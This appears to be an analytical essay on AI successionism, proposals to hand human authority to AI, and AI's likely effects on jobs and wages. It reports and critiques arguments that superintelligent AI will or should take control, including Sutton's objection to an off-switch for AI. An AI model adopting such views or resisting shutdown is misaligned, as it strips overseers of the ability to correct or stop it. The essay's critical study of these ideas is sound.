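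Someone can think machine minds would be wonderful without wanting them to replace humans, since billions of them could exist alongside people. To argue for replacement, a successionist also has to show that humans and machines would compete for something scarce, such as energy, or that human control would hold the machines back. Some at the symposium skipped this step. A researcher from a leading AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on in them. That reasoning would also imply that a library could adequately replace people, since it preserves human writing.

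Samuel herself replies in Vox that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us". This leaves open whether people are entitled to prefer humanity to something better. She grants the successionists that human beings have always changed, and that telling people to stay as they are offers little guidance for the next million years.

In 2015 Larry Page, one of Google's founders, called Elon Musk a "speciesist" because Musk objected to letting digital minds take over. The word means someone who unfairly prefers their own species, and it suggests a comparison with racism. The criticism would be fair if someone didn't care whether a conscious machine suffered, but not if they would grant the machine rights and would just rather not give it control of the planet.

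Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022, relies less on consciousness. Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" based on faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. He wants people to speed this up by developing AI as fast as they can, and he has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Even if the universe has such a drive, it doesn't follow that people should help it. The universe also tends towards disorder, and few people think we have a duty to increase it.

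### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton is the successionist AI researchers find hardest to ignore. He helped create reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from trial and reward, and in 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. That year he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or AI-augmented people was inevitable.

His argument has four steps. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, so there is no agreement on how to run the world. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. They won't stop at the human level. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

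Patel accepted all four steps, but together they make succession look likely only if nobody acts to prevent it, which is a much weaker claim than that it is inevitable. Countries have sometimes restricted a technology without a world government, as in the biological weapons treaty that Joy took as a model, though that treaty is a weak precedent for AI. The last step is also less certain than it sounds, because the cleverest people seldom rule. Sutton can reply that the gap between a superintelligence and a person would be more like the gap between a person and a chimpanzee, and chimpanzees control very little.

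Sutton recognizes that something inevitable can still be bad, and he gives separate reasons for welcoming machine successors. He argues that people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and that building intelligence would be a triumph of that effort. He also sees it as a turning point for the universe, which has gone from dust to stars, then planets, then life. Life copies itself without understanding how it works. AI would begin an age of design, in which minds understand intelligence well enough to change it and build new kinds. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urged people to embrace this "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

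The contrast between copying and design doesn't describe current AI very well, because companies grow their models through training, as Yudkowsky and Soares stress, and don't fully understand the result. Sutton's pride is premature if it depends on our understanding what we create.

Sutton also thinks people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel answered that kinship alone is not a good reason to hand over power, since the Nazis were human and people who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would not happily hand over power to them. Sutton said that a lot depends on how people feel about change, and that he is open to it because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Patel replied that a Russian who was sick of the tsar in the 1900s would still have been wise to ask what kind of change was on offer,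 because the Bolsheviks were also a change.

Patel's objection is stronger because it doesn't call for controlling everything AIs do. He compared them with children, whom parents can teach to be honest without planning their careers. When Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach, Patel said there probably weren't, but that this doesn't stop people from educating their children.

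Sutton uses the comparison with children to argue against controlling AI. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* includes a Wall Street Journal excerpt in which he asked whether a parent would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But people who don't want to die are rarely concerned about their DNA. And parents can manage without such a button partly because a child is weak for many years and grows up among people who can restrain it.

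He had made a gentler case in Toronto in 2023. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that people should treat some AIs, though not self-driving cars, more like citizens than tools, and that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be wrong. He thought people and AIs could live together despite having different goals, as people already do with one another. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google added that history holds virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, though the dodo is a possible counterexample.

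In his conversation with Patel, Sutton said that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his view that succession is inevitable, because people cannot refuse something inevitable, and many would probably refuse succession if they could. Sutton also says that most people have never had much influence over events. That is true of atom bombs and national governments, but many people would see it as a reason to want more influence rather than to accept having none.

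### Welcoming it, expecting it and changing people instead

Some people whom critics call successionists don't want succession. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man at a big AI company who told her that a superintelligence would end up ruling everyone. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he saw no way to stop superintelligence from arriving and no other possibility once it did. His forecast is much like Sutton's, but he didn't share Sutton's pride in it, and his greatest fear was that everyone might die.

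Teslo separates people who would accept human extinction from "handoverists", who want humanity to survive but entrust its future to AI. She cites the writer Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. People might live very well under such an AI, but this would still be succession, because the AI would shape the future and people would live in it at the AI's discretion. Teslo asks how anyone could be sure enough that the AI was benevolent, and how most of humanity would get to consent.

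Transhumanists want technology to transform people by giving them much longer lives, better minds and perhaps eventually the ability to upload themselves into computers. The investor Peter Thiel is an example. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quotes an interview in which Thiel hesitated for a long time over whether the human race should survive, said yes, and then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Unlike successionists, who are content to create machines that replace them, transhumanists hope to be part of the future in some form.

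Émile Torres, a philosopher and fierce critic of both camps, thinks the difference between them can mislead. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that many transhumanists reject AI successors but still want transformed humans to take over from our biological species. Anyone who declined the transformation could become as obsolete as under Faggella's plan. That seems right if the transformed humans would push out everyone else. But if transformation were a free choice and the unchanged kept their rights, it would be more like elective surgery than extinction.

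Musk's position is hard to classify. He argued with Page against letting digital minds take over, and he founded Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, partly to help people merge with AI. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Musk didn't say in the post what would happen to humans after the handover, but the AI researcher Gary Marcus took him to mean that he was ready to replace them with machines.

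### The dispute of November 2026

The argument over handing authority to AI reached the heads of the leading AI companies in late November 2026. On the 25th, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. She relied on unnamed people who knew of the company's internal discussions, and she cited a product slide, several years old, that had come out in litigation and described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

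The case for handing control to AI starts from self-driving cars. Once statistics show that they are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. By the same reasoning, once AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control looks irrational or even unethical. Mills linked this thinking to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had said in February that people would want to leave decisions to AI where lives and safety were at stake. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had also described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

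The comparison with cars works well for part of the problem. A passenger tells a self-driving car where to go, and nearly everyone agrees that it should get there safely. But governments have to decide which goals to pursue, and a safety record can't settle citizens' disagreements about those goals.

Executives at rival companies rejected handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover "terrible", according to Castro (2026), *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, in Newsweek. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, but that only some of them thought a handover would be good.

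Amodei denied the charge the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said AI should answer to "legitimate democratic processes". He argued that an autocrat might also decide things faster, but that this would not justify giving up self-determination. He said he opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its story.

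Not everyone believed him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks, although Castro reports that he pointed to essays and interviews in which he had argued for democratic oversight. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other leaders at the company. Williams also repeats Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, but this is one observer's estimate and should carry little weight.

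Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is sensible, and his remark about turning over safety-critical cases is compatible with it. But the distinction may be harder to maintain in practice. A minister who lets AI draft the budget, forecast its effects and answer the objections has delegated only tasks, though the minister may have little left to decide. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors expect people to lose control in this way, without anyone choosing to hand it over.

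Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that any of the companies has a way to avoid handover. In *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that most of their leaders know handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan, and hope to work something out later with the help of wiser AIs. He knows of only one alternative that is less doomed, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

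## The view that people will stay useful

Some writers doubt that machines will become able to do what people do, or that firms and governments will let them. Zvi Mowshowitz and Richard Sutton expect both to happen, though Mowshowitz dreads a handover to machines and Sutton welcomes one. The doubters point out that people have feared for two centuries that machines would leave them with nothing to do, and that more people have jobs today than ever before.

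### What Joy left out

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, raised this doubt within weeks of Bill Joy's essay. They thought Joy saw the technologies clearly but could not see anything that might control them. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), they compared him with the futurists of the 1950s, who expected every home to have its own nuclear power plant because reactors would get smaller and cheaper and factories would mass-produce them. But protesters, regulators, worried scientists and the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl got in the way, and home reactors never arrived.

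Brown and Duguid thought futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every later step as trivial once somebody has taken the first. Joy, for example, had reasoned from peptides that copy themselves in a laboratory to a new species of robot.

They also gave the example of genetic engineering, which had seemed unstoppable a year earlier. By 2000 Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds, and food producers faced consumer boycotts. This example has held up less well. Farmers now plant genetically modified crops on well over 100 million hectares, and these crops make up more than nine-tenths of American maize and soya, though most of Europe grows almost none. Public opposition greatly affected where farmers used the technology but did not stop its use.

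Brown and Duguid's claims about robots have held up least well. They thought robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language or common sense. AI systems now converse fluently and solve mathematical problems no one had solved before. But Brown and Duguid's main claim is about society and does not depend on those claims. They wrote that artificial life would not threaten society until it could "survive a committee meeting, join a union, pass a law", because people steer technology through committees, unions and parliaments.

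Jan Kulveit and his co-authors would challenge them on this point. A regulator that relies on AI to read the evidence and draft the rules is a weaker check on AI than the regulators who slowed nuclear power were on that industry, because they didn't rely on reactors to do this work.

The Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) answered Joy differently. The institute, a transhumanist think tank, expected people to keep up with machines by integrating with them, partly through devices that connect directly to the body.

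### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a much more detailed version of the argument Brown and Duguid made a quarter of a century earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that its effects depend on what people do with it.

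Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that forecasters often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and organisations gradually adapt their work to them. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up invention, but the other stages remain about as slow as before.

Reorganizing work around a new technology can take decades. Electricity did little for factory productivity until nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, according to research by the economic historian Paul David. Owners gained little from simply electrifying an existing factory. The large gains came when they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised people.

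AI also improves more slowly at tasks where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through practice too, but they needed more than two decades because they couldn't be allowed to learn through repeated crashes. Much of a firm's knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI can't simply read it.

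Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working time telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. They quote Karen Levy's description of lorry drivers, who also inspect the vehicle, secure the freight, keep food at the right temperature, talk to customers and sometimes wait hours for a loading bay. A lorry that drives itself on the motorway leaves most of those tasks undone.

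However, the growing need for control that they describe does not guarantee a growing number of jobs in it if AI can do the checking. They list ways to supervise AI without having a person approve every decision, and one is to have language models judge whether another system's action is safe. They also grant that a person who has to approve everything tends to start approving things without checking them or to lose out to a less careful competitor, which is close to what Mowshowitz fears. They think firms will keep people in control anyway because poorly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. That is a good reason as long as people catch mistakes that another AI would miss.

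### A prediction that could fail

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make a prediction that others can check, which is to their credit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because they think chance limits how well anyone can forecast an election and trained people are already close to that limit.

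In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), de Neufville withdrew his view from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the matter, but he could cite a July announcement that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled people on ForecastBench, a standard test. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), Alexander wrote that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions.

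The prediction may survive this, because we would expect a tie if people and machines had both reached the limit. But a tie is enough to threaten human forecasters' jobs. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Economic obsolescence depends on price as well as skill, so a machine that only matches them can take their work if it is cheaper and faster.

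### How the view has changed

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated their core thesis that a long chain of causes connects what AI can do to its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. Their forecast covers only the next few decades. In their original essay, they said that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

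Narayanan stated the framework's limits more plainly in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul (Narayanan, 2026). He said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. Even then, he argued, no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. An AI might design a cancer drug overnight, but clinical trials can need thousands of people and take ten to fifteen years.

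Narayanan's best new evidence is about reliability. Suppose an AI agent succeeds at 70 per cent of its tasks. If it always succeeds at the same ones, a firm can leave those to it, but if its failures are unpredictable, somebody has to check everything. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

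He also explained why AI had not replaced software engineers. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then test it, deliver it and take responsibility for the result. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work. Even if AI reduced coding time to nothing, two-thirds of the work would remain, so a team could finish at most one and a half times as many projects. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that writing code ten times faster means needing a tenth of the engineers. But it assumes that AI will not learn to do the rest of the job, which is what the two sides disagree about. *at a glance* lists a June 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor called "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't". That title rules out the discontinuity that Narayanan allowed for a month later.

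Narayanan has conceded a lot elsewhere. The seminar abstract in *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) describes the automation of most cognitive labour as a possibility "worth taking seriously". In an interview quoted in Kling's *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (2026), Narayanan says he expects AI to do any task that people can specify precisely. He thinks people are very unlikely to hand over what he calls "interstitial tasks", such as working out what to do next, because of "unknown unknowns". Those unknowns are a good reason for people to keep this work, but a weaker reason to expect that they will, since firms often take risks they should not.

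In the keynote, Narayanan said that a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI were well behaved, and that avoiding it would take policy, politics and hard work. His position is surprisingly close to Kulveit's. Both want people to keep their role in society and think they may have to fight for it, though Narayanan is much more hopeful that they will succeed.

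Other versions of the view are closer to plain forecasts. *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reports a talk in which the economist Tyler Cowen predicted that AI would change jobs and status radically without causing mass unemployment. He expects "human bottlenecks" to limit the rise in annual economic growth to about half a percentage point, from 2 per cent to 2.5. He also expects many people to find new work running experiments and gathering data for AI.

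### The record since the Luddites

In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth review what happened to workers after the Luddites' defeat. They conclude that the machines did not impoverish workers in general, because these could take over only a limited range of human activities and increased the demand for other kinds of work. But many historians think that ordinary British wages rose little before about 1840.

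Handloom weavers did much worse than average. Britain had about 240,000 of them in the cotton trade in 1820, about 43,000 in 1850 and only a few thousand by the early 1860s. Eric Hobsbawm, in *The Age of Revolution* (1962), put the average weekly wage of a handloom weaver in Bolton at 33 shillings in 1795, 14 shillings in 1815 and five shillings and sixpence around 1830. Wages first fell because handloom weaving was easy to learn and too many people had taken it up. Britain still had only a few thousand power looms in 1815, but their later spread made recovery impossible. The new mills mostly hired women and children, so a weaver's daughter might find work there while her father kept weaving for less and less pay.

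James Bessen, an economist who studies automation, has calculated that machines removed 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cotton cloth during the nineteenth century. The number of American weavers still grew, because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it. Narayanan relies on the same mechanism when he says that cash machines increased the number of bank tellers. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them.

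The mechanism works only while people want much more of the product. American textile employment shrank in the twentieth century, and the number of bank tellers fell by more than a third between 2010 and the early 2020s as customers began to bank on their phones. Narayanan's other cases are radiologists and translators. The number of radiologists has grown, although the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted their near-extinction a decade ago. The effect on even a single occupation can be hard to judge while the change is happening. Narayanan describes translators' employment as more or less stable, but in 2025 he and Kapoor had named translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses.

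Telephone operators are perhaps the best case for separating automation's effect on the workers it replaces from its effect on the availability of work, because American cities switched to mechanical dialling at different times. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities before and after the switch. Women who were already operators were less likely to have a job ten years later, and those who had one were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation. But young women who entered the labour market after the switch were about as likely to find work as those who entered before it, often as secretaries or in restaurants.

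Americans worried about automation again in the early 1960s, when unemployment reached an average of 6.7 per cent in 1961. In 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal warned President Johnson that computers and automatic machines were breaking the link between jobs and income, and called for a guaranteed income. Johnson set up a national commission, which reported in 1966 that technology destroys particular jobs but that weak demand was the main reason for high unemployment. By 1969 unemployment was 3.5 per cent, and employment had grown from about 66 million in 1961 to about 78 million.

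The commission was right about the 1960s, but a large tax cut and the Vietnam War contributed to the boom, so the decade doesn't clearly show what automation does by itself. Many displaced workers didn't benefit from the boom. The number of soft-coal miners had fallen from about 416,000 in 1950 to about 169,000 in 1960, as machines replaced miners and customers switched to oil and gas. New jobs in Detroit or California were little help to a middle-aged miner in West Virginia who couldn't sell his house.

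*New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, provides the most impressive evidence that new work appears. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles and adds new ones as people report them. Autor and his colleagues compared editions of this index and estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of job that did not exist in 1940, such as wind turbine technician. Nobody in 1940 could have listed these jobs, so our inability to name the jobs of 2060 is poor evidence that there won't be any.

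In the same study, however, Autor and his colleagues found that much of the new work before 1980 was in factories and offices and paid middling wages, but since then it has been mostly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, badly paid services. They also found that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980 than before, while technologies that help workers have not increased demand more strongly to compensate.

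### Why the alarms keep coming

Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, has proposed an explanation for why such worries recur. She begins *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) with a paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Adults later had similar fears about television, video games and social media.

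Orben's cycle starts when many people, usually the young, take up a new technology and others begin to blame it for changes they dislike. Politicians then adopt the worry, which wins them attention, but they leave scientists to find out what is wrong and what to do about it, which Orben calls political outsourcing. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they treat the technology as unprecedented and make little use of research on the previous one. They argue about basic questions and need years to produce good evidence. Before they have useful answers, the worry moves on to a newer technology and the cycle begins again. Orben named the cycle after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever.

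Orben argues that the cycle keeps anyone from finding out in time whether a worry is justified, which would be just as bad if one of the technologies were dangerous. She does not claim that every worry is false. Her cases also concern harm to children from media, which differs from a weaver's fear for his wages. Her account can help explain why alarm about AI spread so fast, alongside surveys of who is afraid, but it includes no estimate of how many jobs AI will take.

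### Does the record apply to AI?

Robin Hanson (2015) made the argument from history in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, a review of a book that predicted mass unemployment from robots. He pointed out that machines had been taking jobs for centuries, that workers had always found new ones, and that many earlier warnings had proved false. He asked why the next few decades should be different. He also bet $1,200, at odds of twelve to one, that labour's share of American income would not fall below 40 per cent by 2025. He was right, as the share was still above 50 per cent.

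The argument is an induction from earlier waves of mechanisation. Each wave eliminated many jobs, but total employment then recovered. AI is another such wave, so total employment will probably recover again.

The two-hundred-year record contains few cases if we count only the waves big enough to frighten a whole society. Suppose there were five. If we know only that *n* trials have all gone well, a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that the next will go badly at 1/(*n* + 2), which is one in seven after five good outcomes. Counting years instead of waves gives a similar figure. After 200 good years, the chance of at least one bad year in the next thirty is 30/231, or about 13 per cent. This method is crude, and anyone who knows why workers found new jobs can make a better estimate. But it shows that the record alone leaves a substantial chance of an exception.

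Mokyr and his colleagues attribute the recovery after the Luddites to the narrowness of the machines. The power loom could weave, but it could not keep accounts, nurse the sick or repair itself, so people moved to work that machines could not do. If AI is also narrow, the earlier waves are a good guide to its effects. If it comes to do everything people can do, they are not, because there would be no such work left to move to. *ai is not normal technology* raises a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike past technologies.

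theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will cover the full range of human abilities. This pseudonymous writer has yet to hear why any particular human task should be beyond AI, given that a company can pay people to record themselves doing it and train a model on the recordings. That is a plausible method for tasks that people do often and in similar ways. It is less obviously a method for Narayanan's interstitial tasks, where nobody yet knows what doing the job well would look like. And covering every ability would not quite settle the matter, because economists disagree about whether people could still earn a living beside machines that were better at everything, and about whether the fate of horses is a fair guide.

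Hanson might reply that people always think the latest machine is different. They do, and most of them have been wrong. But their mistake about the power loom has no bearing on what AI can do, so we still have to examine AI itself. Hanson did so in 2015, when he asked experienced AI researchers how far their subfields had come in twenty years. The typical answer was 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human level. At that rate, he calculated, many subfields would need two to four centuries to get there. Few people would defend that estimate now, and much of his confidence rested on it.

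People who look back will always find that humanity survived, because a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to count it. Philosophers dispute how much this weakens the evidence from past false alarms, but it is a reason not to take much comfort from them when the fear is extinction. People would survive mass unemployment and could record it, so the good record on jobs is evidence about jobs. That record cannot simply be applied to the disaster that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe.

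Some warnings also look like false alarms only because people acted on them. Brown and Duguid mention the year 2000 bug, which could have confused computers that stored years as two digits. Programmers spent years fixing it, very little went wrong, and many people decided it had never been a danger. Brown and Duguid think Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells also helped prevent the futures they predicted. This is generous to Malthus, since farmers would have wanted better yields whether or not he had warned of famine. But if they are right about any of these cases, a sceptic can't use that case as a reason to ignore the next warning.

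### What forecasters got wrong

Recent forecasts of AI progress were mostly too low, which is evidence against the view that people habitually exaggerate new technology. In October 2026, Todd (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026) scored eighteen months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic.

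The errors were largest in mathematics. Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. By September it had scored 94 per cent. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to need until about 2054 to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026.

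Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of this, because they argue that a high score does not quickly change the economy. Todd's results support them on that point. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd agreed with them, and they were right. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, sees the same pattern in daily life. His *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) describes people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

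Revenue is harder for them to explain, because customers pay for products rather than test scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July. AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4 per cent. These figures are compatible with a change that takes decades, but they suggest that adoption, like invention, is moving faster than forecasters thought.

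People seem to be much worse at predicting technology's effects on society than at predicting the technology itself. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that his technical predictions held up but most of his political and cultural ones did not. Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that social effects are harder to predict, and argue that governments should therefore prepare to adapt instead of relying on forecasts. They are right, but their expectation that people will move into jobs controlling AI deserves the same caution, because it is also a prediction about society.

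The quiet labour market does not yet show which side is right, because both expected it. Todd did so even though he thought there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and Narayanan and Kapoor did so because they think economic change takes decades. Their forecasts should start to differ when firms can trust AI agents to do important work unsupervised. If reliability keeps improving as slowly as Narayanan measured, firms will need people to check the work for a long time, but if it starts to catch up with accuracy, much of the delay he expects could disappear.

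## Whether human work would keep its value

Arvind Narayanan expects firms to need people for a long time because AI makes unpredictable mistakes. If machines became reliable and could do every job, some economists think people would still earn a living, because the machines would be needed for more valuable work. Others expect wages to fall below the cost of food and rent. Both groups use much the same theory, and differ mainly over how scarce computing, land and energy would be.

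### Displacement and demand

Economists who study automation usually think of a job as a bundle of tasks. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, 2018) sets out the best-known version of this model, in which a machine that takes over a task has two opposite effects. It displaces the people who did the task, who then have to compete for other work. It also makes the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it or have money left for other things, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. New tasks may also appear.

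Workers can have more to fear from a mediocre machine than from an excellent one, as long as there are other tasks they can move to. Suppose a bakery buys a kneading machine. If the machine halves the price of bread, the bakery may attract so many customers that it needs more people to serve them than it ever needed for kneading. If the machine costs only a little less than the person who kneaded, bread stays almost as expensive and that person is out of work. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) makes a similar distinction for generative AI, separating the effect of a firm becoming more productive from the change in the tasks that each type of worker does.

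As machines take more tasks, human work becomes more likely to lose value, because displaced workers have to compete for the tasks that remain. Earlier fears about automation passed because people have so far had plenty of other work to move to, unlike horses when machines replaced them.

### What happened to horses

In 1983 Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, warned that people would lose their place in production much as horses lost theirs when farmers bought tractors. According to Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, about seventy years after the first passenger railways. Trains had taken over long journeys and steam engines drove the mills, but horses still ploughed fields and pulled carts through towns. Then the internal combustion engine arrived, and by 1924 fewer than two million working horses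 were left. Clark observes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

More horses were at work in 1900 than a century earlier, even though many new machines had been introduced in between. The internal combustion engine then replaced horses because it could do the tasks that the earlier machines had left to them.

Unlike horses, people can learn new work, own the machines that replace them, and vote for governments that tax the machines' owners. When lorries replaced horses, a carter could learn to drive one. But learning new work helps only while there are tasks that machines do worse or at greater cost. Ownership helps only those who own something, and many people own very little. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors fear that votes may lose some of their force once governments stop needing workers. The comparison with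 horses is therefore a poor forecast for people in general, but a fairly good one for someone with no savings in a country that gives her no support.

### A clerk who is worse at everything

The main reason to think people would keep their jobs is comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. It holds that a less able producer can still gain from trade by specializing in the work where its disadvantage is smallest.

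Suppose a clinic has one AI system and cannot get another. In an hour, the AI can read 60 medical scans or write 30 letters to patients, while a clerk can read 2 scans or write 10 letters. The AI is thirty times as fast as the clerk at scans and three times as fast at letters.

The AI runs for ten hours a day, and the clinic has to send 80 letters. If the AI writes them, it spends two hours and forty minutes on them and can read 440 scans in the remaining time. If the clerk spends eight hours writing them instead, the AI can read 600. Her day's work lets the clinic read 160 more scans, although she could read only 16 herself in that time. If the clinic earns $2 for each scan, the extra scans bring in $320 a day, so it could pay her up to $40 an hour.

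Comparative advantage keeps the clerk in work only if the AI's time is scarce, so that writing letters would take it away from more valuable work. If only 400 scans came in each day, the AI could read them all, write every letter and still have forty minutes to spare, and the clerk would add nothing.

### When computing becomes cheap

Suppose the clinic can now rent as much extra computing as it likes. An hour of the AI's time costs $120 at first. The AI needs twenty minutes to write the ten letters that take the clerk an hour, so replacing an hour of her work costs $40, and the clinic will not pay her more than that.

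Then the price of computing falls by nine-tenths, and later by nine-tenths again. The most she can earn falls from $40 an hour to $4, and then to $0.40. For a forty-hour week, that is $1,600, then $160, then $16. If her rent and food cost $600 a week, she can live on only the first wage. Switching to scans would pay even less, since two scans take the AI two minutes. The principle still holds, and letters are still her comparative advantage, but they no longer pay enough for her to live on.

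She may not get even that wage. If the clinic spends $5 an hour on her desk, payroll administration and someone to check her letters, then once computing can do her work for $4 an hour, employing her would be more expensive even if she worked for nothing. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a common comparison in which people are to a superintelligence as ants are to people. A superintelligence might find it useful to trade with people because its own time is valuable, but our time is valuable too, and we don't hire ants because dealing with them would be more trouble than their work is worth.

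The two results depend on different assumptions about whether the clinic can buy more computing for less than the clerk needs to live on. If the supply of computing is fixed, every letter the AI writes means two fewer scans, but if the supply is cheap and growing, the clinic can rent another machine and get both.

The real economy lies somewhere between these cases, because companies keep making more chips and customers keep finding more uses for them. The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that demand for computing could keep it scarce enough for people to keep earning good wages. That is possible, but the clerk's wage can fall even if computing stays expensive. If engineers find a way to write letters with a tenth of the computing, the ceiling on her wage falls from $40 to $4, even though an hour of the AI's time still costs $120.

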